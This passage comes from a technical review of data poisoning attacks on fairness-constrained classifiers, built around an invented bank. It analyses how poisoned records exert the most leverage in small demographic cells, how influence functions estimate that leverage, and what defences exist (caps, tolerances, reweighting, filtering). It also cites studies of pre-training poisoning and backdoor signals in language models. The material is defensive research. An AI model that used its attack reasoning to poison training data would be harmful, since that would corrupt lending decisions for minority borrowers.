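An influence function estimates the effect of a group of records by adding up their separate effects. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested this approximation with logistic regression on five data sets, including hospital readmissions and spam. For each data set they built 1,700 groups, each with 0.25% to 25% of the training records. They tried to make the approximation fail by choosing records that resembled each other or pushed a prediction in the same direction. They removed each group, retrained the model and compared the actual change with the estimated one.

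The predictions were often badly wrong about the size of the effects but nearly right about their order. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was between 0.89 and 0.99, where 1 means the two orders agree perfectly. The predictions usually underestimated the effect of removing a group. Koh and colleagues point out that influence functions tend to overestimate the effect of adding a group, as a poisoner does.

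The reason is that a group of records changes the curvature of the loss as well as its gradient. A Newton step corrects for this by using the Hessian of the changed data. For k identical records added to a logistic regression, it divides the first-order prediction by

1 + k w xᵀH⁻¹x

where x is the record's features, w is the predicted probability of repayment times one minus that probability, and H is the Hessian summed over the clean records. The correction is largest when few clean records resemble the poison, which is likely in a small group.

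In the earlier example with a separate parameter for each group, the divisor is one plus the ratio of poisoned to clean records in the group. Suppose an attacker adds 53 minority borrowers who repaid to the bank's 1,000 records, making ε 5%. The first-order sum predicts that the minority's parameter will rise by 1.32. (The earlier figure of 1.25 came from multiplying the influence by ε instead of by 53/1,000, the ratio of poisoned to clean records in the whole dataset.) Dividing by 1.53 gives 0.86, close to the exact value of 0.84. Adding 53 majority borrowers who repaid raises the majority's parameter by only 0.084. Poisoning the smaller cell therefore has ten times the effect of poisoning the larger one, while the influence function predicts fifteen times.

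The predicted ranking can also be wrong. Koh and colleagues constructed artificial data in which the first-order prediction and the Newton step had opposite signs. They found that when the correction is large for some groups and small for others, the predicted order may be wrong even if each group consists of copies of a single record. They could not explain why the predictions were so much more accurate on real data than the theory guaranteed.

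Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, answered part of that question for logistic regression with normally distributed features. They removed k of n records from a model with d features, where k and d were both much smaller than √n. Once k exceeds d, the influence function's worst error over all possible groups is of order (k/n)², ignoring logarithmic factors, so it vanishes faster than a first-order effect. The linear theory of maximum bias needs a bound like this, which holds for every group. When k is smaller than d, a term of order √k d^(3/2)/n² dominates the error, and the Newton step is much more accurate. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) notes that influence functions become less accurate when the number of parameters is comparable to the number of records, and even less accurate when it is much larger.

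Interactions also affect how much damage a given shift in the parameters does, because the clean loss near an unconstrained optimum rises with the square of the distance from it. In the bank's model with separate parameters, poison in the cell of minority borrowers who repaid raises the clean loss by about 7.5ε², compared with 0.28ε² for poison in the corresponding majority cell. The smaller cell is still the better target, but doubling the poison roughly quadruples the damage, so the total cannot be calculated by adding separate effects.

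Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) added this kind of squared term to the ordinary sum in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*. They tested it on groups of similar records in six combinations of data set and model, with models ranging from logistic regression to a small image network. The ordinary sum's rank correlation with retraining ranged from strong to almost zero. The extra term improved the correlation in every case, by as much as 0.67. Poisoned records in one cell share a label and often resemble each other, so the ordinary sum is least reliable for this kind of group.

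A sum near zero can also result from large effects that cancel. In *Groups Don't Move as One*, Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) found that the approximation error tended to be larger when the members of a group had more varied effects. They compared their predictions with a modified training problem instead of full retraining, so the result is weaker evidence about how poison would affect a newly trained model.

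### Networks with no unique optimum

The influence function requires an inverse Hessian, which may not exist for a neural network because some combinations of parameters can change without changing the loss. The loss then has no single optimum whose movement one could calculate. Training also usually stops before reaching an optimum.

In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) found that influence estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deep and wide ones, and highly imprecise on ImageNet, a very large image collection. The results also depended on the test image and on weight decay, a penalty that keeps parameters small. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) re-examined these experiments, including how researchers check whether an influence estimate is correct.

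The usual remedy is to replace the Hessian with an approximation that cannot have negative curvature, then add a constant λ, called damping, to the curvature in every direction. Bae and colleagues showed in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) that the result estimates how the existing network would change if someone adjusted its fit to one record while keeping its outputs and parameters close to their current values, rather than the effect of retraining. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopted this interpretation for language models. The estimate may suit a bank that updates an old network with a new batch of files, but it is less suitable for one that trains a new network on poisoned data.

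Damping can also understate the leverage of a small cell. In the bank's model with separate parameters, the minority's parameter has a curvature of 0.024 and the majority's has 0.2. Without damping, a borrower who repaid has 15 times as much influence in the minority as in the majority. With λ = 0.01 the ratio falls to 11, and with λ = 0.1 it falls to about 4. The ranking stays the same, but the result of testing the 1/p law with damped estimates would depend partly on the choice of λ.

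Schioppa and colleagues argued in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023) that most of the technical problems have workable solutions, but that small differences between two training runs grow as training continues. An influence estimate may therefore predict the next few training steps well but the final network poorly.

The formula for measured rates does not need a Hessian. If a network's decisions stay the same, refused poison shifts a small cell's measured rate exactly as it would for any other classifier, and output adjustment responds to that shift as before. The main complication is that the network may memorise the poison. In their survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) note that deep networks can do this without getting much worse on clean records.

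Suppose a network fits every training record perfectly, including the poisoned ones. Both groups then have a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of 0% on the training data, so equalized odds already holds. The constraint has nothing to correct and gives small cells no extra leverage. If the bank instead measures the rates on records held out from training, and the attacker has poisoned those too, the 1/p shift returns. Whether cell size matters may therefore depend on which records the bank uses to check fairness.

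### Results that change between training runs

Two networks trained on the same data can differ because they started from different random parameters or processed the records in a different order. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on handwritten digits twice, changing only the order of two images. The estimated influence of one image was high when it came early and much lower when it came later.

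Randomness can also leave no single correct ranking. In an example from the same paper, deleting one harmful record raises accuracy by 0.1 points in every run, and deleting another raises it by 1 point in one run out of ten, so the average effects are equal. Someone who trains once is more likely to benefit from deleting the first record, but someone who trains many networks and keeps the best should delete the second. Two cells could differ in the same way, with poison in one causing a small loss every time and poison in the other causing a serious loss in rare cases.

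Panda and colleagues measure a record's influence by how easily one could tell from the results of training whether the record was present. They argue that after many similar training steps, a single number summarises how easy this is, so records can be ranked again. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, also study the whole distribution of trained models. They found training examples that greatly changed the spread of results without necessarily changing the average. They also derived influence functions without assuming a convex loss, by differentiating through the steps of training and taking a limit. Influence functions may thus have a valid meaning for networks, but that meaning concerns many possible training runs and may not describe the one network that a bank uses.

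In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested influence functions by changing the training data. They trained language models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), with and without the sentences that contained a chosen grammatical pattern or fact. They checked whether three approximate methods traced the learned behaviour back to those sentences. The highest-scoring records were relevant on average but did not always contain the pattern or fact, and the results varied with the method, the model's size and the type of pattern. An influence score in a large network is therefore useful for choosing which records to investigate, but it is weak evidence that one cell has exactly twice the leverage of another.

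### Damage that follows other scaling laws

In smooth problems, the parameters move in proportion to ε and the clean loss usually rises in proportion to ε². Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) proved this for a broad class of unconstrained models in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, but their language models behaved differently. They trained these models with different shares of randomly poisoned text and measured the increase in perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. The increase was roughly proportional to ε^a, where a was not a whole number and changed with the model's size and the length of training.

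They reproduced this behaviour in a regression model in which rare, extreme values carry much of the information. The training procedure limits extreme values to reduce the effect of poison, but a tighter limit also discards useful data. If q describes how quickly extreme values become rare, the best compromise gives an exponent of q/(q + 2) when the number of features grows in proportion to the number of records, and 2 − 2/q when there is ample data for each feature. For q = 4, these exponents are 0.67 and 1.5, so doubling the poison multiplies the damage by 1.6 and 2.8 respectively, compared with 4 in a smooth problem.

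An exponent below 1 means the damage curve is infinitely steep at ε = 0, so the loss has no finite gross-error sensitivity. Halder and colleagues did not study groups, but their result suggests how the 1/p law could fail. If the damage in a cell depended only on the ratio of poisoned to clean records there, an exponent of a would make the damage grow as 1/pᵃ. Small cells would still be more vulnerable, but with a = 0.67, halving a cell would multiply the damage by about 1.6 instead of 2.

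Granziol and Flynn (2025), in *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, found a more familiar curve for backdoor attacks, in which poisoned records teach a model to respond to a hidden signal. In their regression model with very weak regularisation, the average response to the signal is

2θ / (1/α² + θ)

where θ is the share of records that contain the signal and α is its strength. This has the same shape as r/(p + r), the poisoned share of a cell, with 1/α² in place of p. The response is linear at first and then levels off. Experiments with an image network showed a similar rise and plateau. Granziol and Flynn measured the response to a planted signal, whereas Halder and colleagues measured the loss on clean text, so the two results do not conflict. An experiment on fairness could find different laws for the measured gap and for clean accuracy in the same network.

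### Fairness constraints on neural networks

The closest experiments on fairness-constrained networks do not vary cell size under poisoning. Wang, Rockafellar and Ban's digit experiment, for example, removed only single training images.

Xian and Zhao adjusted the outputs of small neural networks that predicted income from 1.66 million census records and of BERT, a language model that predicted occupations from 393,423 biographies. They used only clean data and averaged their results over five random seeds. They also tested networks trained adversarially to hide group membership, and found this training unstable because the goals of accuracy and fairness conflicted.

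When they set a very small tolerance, their method's accuracy fell faster, and the fairness it achieved on the adjustment data did not always carry over to new data. They attribute this partly to overfitting and partly to errors in predicting group membership. A poisoning experiment on such networks would need clean control runs at every tolerance and cell size, because a strict constraint on a small cell can produce unstable results even without an attacker.

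## What reduces the exposure of small groups

Poison shifts a cell's measured rate by at most max(F, 1 − F) × s, where F is the clean rate and s is the poisoned share of the cell's records. A bank can reduce s by adding genuine records to the cell or by limiting doubtful ones. It can also make the classifier respond less to the measured rate, or try to find the poison and remove it. (The calculations for the invented bank are again not from published papers.)

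### Verified records and a cap on the rest

If the broker adds ten files of minority borrowers who repaid but whom the classifier refuses, the group's measured true positive rate falls from 60% to 48%. If the bank had first collected 40 more genuine files from the same kind of borrower, the rate would fall only to 53% (48 of 90). Doubling the weight of the cell's existing records would not help, because it would double the weight of the poison too.

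Extra records only dilute the poison, and the attacker can respond by adding more. A cap sets a limit that does not depend on the attacker's budget. Suppose the bank has verified the group and outcome of V people in a cell and admits at most cV unverified records. Even if every unverified record is poisoned, the rate shifts by no more than

max(F, 1 − F) × c/(1 + c)

Neither p nor ε appears in this limit, so a small cell is no more exposed than a large one. To keep the shift within 5 percentage points when F is 0.6, the bank can admit one unverified record for every eleven verified ones. With 40 verified minority borrowers who repaid, it can admit three unverified records, which could lower the rate to 55.8%. With 600 verified majority borrowers who repaid and an F of 0.8, the bank can admit 40 unverified records and stay within the same 5 points. The cap has to be proportional to the cell's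 size, since 40 unverified records in the minority's cell could lower its rate to 30%.

The cap discards genuine data. If the bank had verified only 20 of its 40 minority borrowers who repaid, it would admit one of the others and discard the remaining 19 genuine records. The standard error of the cell's rate would rise from 7.7 to 10.7 points, and this loss of precision is worthwhile only if poisoning is a serious possibility. The cap also does not protect against an employee who can alter verified records or move people out of the cell.

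### A tolerance that matches the smallest cell

The bank can instead leave the poisoned files in the data and loosen the fairness constraint enough to tolerate the gap they create. Suppose a fair classifier approves 60% of the borrowers who repaid in each group. If ten poisoned files are added to the minority's cell and the classifier refuses them all, the measured gap between the groups becomes 12 points. The bank can keep this classifier if the constraint allows a gap of 12 points.

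The same tolerance can hide unfairness. The bank's original classifier approves 80% of majority borrowers who repaid and 60% of minority borrowers who repaid. If the attacker adds ten minority borrowers whom the classifier approves, the minority's measured rate rises to 34 in 50, or 68%. The measured gap is then 12 points, so the classifier passes despite a true gap of 20 points. With no tolerance, the same ten borrowers could have hidden a gap of only 8 points.

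In general, if a share s of the cell is poisoned, the bank needs a tolerance of Fs to absorb refused poison, and approved poison can hide a further gap of (1 − F)s. The true gap can therefore be as large as s. The table uses F = 0.6.

| Smallest cell's share | Tolerance needed, ε = 0.1% | Largest hidden gap, ε = 0.1% | Tolerance needed, ε = 1% | Largest hidden gap, ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1.5 points | 2.4 points | 12.1 points | 20.2 points |
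| 10% | 0.6 points | 1.0 points | 5.5 points | 9.2 points |
| 20% | 0.3 points | 0.5 points | 2.9 points | 4.8 points |

Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2021), in *Fair Classification with Adversarial Perturbations*, proved a guarantee for a constraint loosened in a similar way. Their attacker sees all the data and changes the recorded group of a fraction ε of the people, and they extend the result to attackers who also change features and labels. They measure fairness as the lowest group's rate divided by the highest, which should be at least τ.

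The guarantee assumes a minimum size, λ. For equal opportunity, people who belong to a given group, repaid, and would get a loan from the best fair classifier must make up at least a share λ of the population. This means λ can be no larger than pF, which is smaller than the cell itself. Ignoring sampling error, the learner then looks for the classifier with the fewest errors whose measured ratio is at least

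τ × ((1 − ε/λ)/(1 + ε/λ))²

It also requires the measured share of such people to be at least λ − ε in every group. This rules out classifiers that approve so few members of a group that a handful of altered records could greatly distort the group's rate.

With enough data, the resulting classifier's error rate exceeds that of the best fair classifier by at most about 2ε. Its true ratio falls short of τ by at most about 8ετ/(λ − 2ε). In the invented bank, the 24 approved minority borrowers who repaid give a λ of 0.024. If τ is 0.8 and ε is 0.1%, the guaranteed ratio is 0.51, compared with 0.73 if λ were 0.1. The guaranteed ratio falls to zero once ε reaches λ/10, which is 0.24% of the bank's records.

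Celis and colleagues also proved that some minimum size is necessary. Without one, under demographic parity with τ = 0.8, no learner with a reasonably flexible set of classifiers can guarantee both a ratio above 0.5 and an excess error below 0.5, however small ε is.

In their experiments, they altered the recorded gender of 3.5% of the people in COMPAS, using two attacks. Compared with an unconstrained classifier, their method raised the ratio of approval rates from 0.80 to 0.92 under the first attack and 0.91 under the second, but lowered accuracy from 67% to 60% and 61%. The output adjustment of Hardt and colleagues, which targets equalized odds, gave a ratio of 0.87 with 65% accuracy under the first attack and 0.83 with 58% under the second. The new method therefore did better on both measures only under the second attack. The experiments did not vary group size.

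### Randomised decisions

The randomised classifiers of Blum and colleagues usually output an ordinary classifier's decision. With probability v, they instead approve the applicant with probability q. The bank can choose v and q separately for each group, so it must know each applicant's group.

Under demographic parity, these two numbers are enough to correct any shift in a group's approval rate. Let F be the clean rate and M the measured one. If M is too low, the proof sets q = 1 and

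v = (F − M)/(1 − M)

If M is too high, it sets q = 0 and v = (M − F)/M. In the earlier example, 1% contamination lowered a 10% minority's measured approval rate from 60% to 54.5%. Ignoring the classifier for 12% of minority applicants and approving all of them, most of whom it would have approved anyway, restores the measured rate to 60%.

The bank does not know F, so it cannot calculate v this way. The formula only proves that a suitable classifier exists, and the learner has to search for one that is at least as accurate on the poisoned data. The correction also does not protect fairness on clean data, because it raises the minority's true approval rate to 64.8% while the majority's stays near 60%. Randomising limits the loss of overall accuracy, but it treats a false shift in the measured rate as if it were real.

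Equalized odds requires the true positive rate and the false positive rate to each be the same across groups. Random approval accepts people who repaid and people who defaulted at the same rate q, so mixing it into a group's classifier always brings that group's true and false positive rates closer together. The bank can therefore make decisions less informative for a well-served group, but not more informative for a poorly served one.

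To match the two groups' rates in the invented table, the bank ignores the classifier for a third of majority borrowers and approves a fifth of them at random. Three refused files in the minority's cell raise the share decided this way from 33% to 40%. If poison makes the minority's two measured rates identical, the bank must ignore the classifier for the entire majority, and randomness no longer prevents a large loss.

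### Removing or reweighting influential records

A more direct remedy is to find the training records that make the classifier unfair. Sattigeri and colleagues do this with the fair infinitesimal jackknife, which cancels the influence of the records that most widen the gap on validation data, without retraining the classifier. Under a linear approximation, dropping every record that widens the gap gives the smallest gap that removing records can achieve. The approximation becomes less accurate as more records are dropped, so they drop only the most influential ones and choose the number that gives the smallest validation gap.

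They also tested the method on a BERT model that identifies toxic comments, comparing comments that mention Muslims with the rest. The demographic-parity gap fell from 0.246 to 0.011, and balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on toxic and non-toxic comments, fell from 58.4% to 57.1%. None of these experiments involved deliberate poisoning. If an attacker's records also reached the validation data, they could distort the gap the method tries to reduce, and would again have the most effect in the smallest cell.

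Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *IFFair*, estimate how each record affects the total loss in each group. They then lower the weights of records that favour one group over the other, rather than dropping those records, and retrain. With logistic regression, the version that sets a separate weight for each record at least halved the unfairness in 19 of 28 combinations of data set and fairness measure. With a neural network, they approximated each record's influence using only the last layer. The network's AUC, a measure of how well it ranks positives above negatives, fell on all seven data sets, by 0.003 to 0.029.

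IFFair may be poorly suited to very small groups because it adds up the losses in each group without dividing by group size. If the majority is nine times as large as the minority, the same change in loss per person counts nine times as much in the majority. Yang and colleagues tested the method on ordinary bias, not poisoning.

Yao and Liu (2023) ran a direct test on poisoned data in *On the Cause of Unfairness*. They flipped labels in Adult at rates that depended on the person's group and set the race of each poisoned record to "white". They then used influence scores to flag suspicious records, removed them and retrained the model. Most of the flagged records were poisoned, and fairness improved. However, they calculated the scores for the feature that the attacker had changed, and a real bank would not know which feature that was. They also warn that removing records can seriously harm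 a model trained on a small data set.

Such a filter could miss refused records that shift a cell's measured rate without changing the classifier's parameters. The constrained influence function includes this effect, but when decisions are yes-or-no, the effect is the same for every refused record in the cell, whether genuine or poisoned. The function can therefore identify the cell where poison would do the most harm, but not which records are poisoned.

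*Fairis* applies reweighting to whole institutions that train a model together. Trivedi and colleagues give institution k a weight proportional to

η − Fₖ

where Fₖ is its own equal-opportunity gap and η is a constant slightly above 1. They prove that an institution's weight falls as its gap grows but never reaches zero, and that an unfair institution cannot obtain the weight of a perfectly fair one. For example, if η is 1.01 and three institutions have gaps of 0.85, 0.22 and 0.22, the most unfair one gets 9% of the weight instead of a third. If the other two also have gaps of 0.80, it gets 28%, so the method gives little protection when honest institutions are already unfair.

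On Taiwanese credit data, Fairis reduced the attacker's weight by 41–54% compared with a rule that ignored the size of each institution's data set. The attacker's accuracy was within 0.04 of an honest institution's. These results assume that institutions report their gaps honestly. Trivedi and colleagues say the most important missing experiment is a comparison with FairTrade, a method that contained a similar attack well in another study.

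Honest institutions with few minority borrowers may also lose weight by chance. Suppose a lender approves 80% of repaying borrowers in both groups but has only ten repaying minority borrowers. Its measured gap will average about 0.10, which reduces its weight by about a tenth. The penalty is modest, but it falls on the lenders with the least data about the minority.

### When a filter mistakes rare records for poison

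Methods that help minority groups and defences against poisoning can work against each other, because both often look for records that a model finds hard to learn. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues tested methods that amplify minority examples. One of them, Just Train Twice, trains a model, treats the records it gets wrong as minority examples, and gives them more weight when training a second model. On two image collections, it selected 95–97% of the smallest group and 98–100% of the poison for extra weight, but only 5–10% of the large groups.

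The researchers also tested EPIc, a defence that repeatedly removes records whose gradients are unlike those of other records. It removed the smallest group's records at about the same rate as the poisoned ones. On photographs of celebrities, accuracy in the worst-served group was 54.8% when the researchers prevented EPIc from removing the smallest group's records and 40.5% when they did not. In both cases, overall accuracy was about 94% and the defence stopped the attack.

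Combining the two kinds of method did not solve the problem. When the defence removed enough poison to stop the attack, it left too few minority records for the other method to help, and when it removed fewer records, the remaining poison was amplified.

A theorem in the same paper explains part of the confusion. Suppose a model gives correct labels a probability of 95% in the group it classifies best. If an attacker flips labels in that group, the model gives the flipped labels a probability of only 5%. In a poorly served group, it might give correct labels a probability of 40%. The usual logarithmic loss is then 3.0 for the poisoned records and 0.9 for the genuine minority records, so any loss threshold low enough to select the minority also selects the poison.

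The theorem explains amplification better than removal. If mislabelled records have the highest losses, a conservative filter could remove them before it removed any minority records. But this ranking of losses depends on the attacker flipping labels in an easy group. Adversarial sampling flips no labels, so its poisoned records may be no harder to learn than other unusual records in the same cell.

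In the invented bank, the broker adds ten files to those of 16 other minority borrowers who repaid but whom the classifier refuses. If a filter removes all 26 as outliers, the cell's measured true positive rate rises to 100%, compared with 80% for the majority. The bank would conclude that it favoured the minority and might start refusing more minority borrowers. Removing any ten of the 26 would restore the correct rate of 60%, but the bank would have to know how many files were poisoned.

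A bank that records group membership could filter each cell separately, so that records in a small cell don't look unusual merely because there are few of them. This would still fail if poisoned records outnumbered clean ones in a cell, because the genuine borrowers would then look like the outliers.

Other defences compare the training data with a trusted set of 10 to 1,000 clean records. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues expect these defences to remove minority records too if the trusted set contains few of them. They suggest using a set balanced across groups, but note that it may be hard to collect enough minority records and keep the set free of poison. A random sample of 100 of the bank's clean records would include only about four minority borrowers who repaid. To balance the set, the bank would have to find and verify more of them, which a workable cap on unverified records would also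 require.
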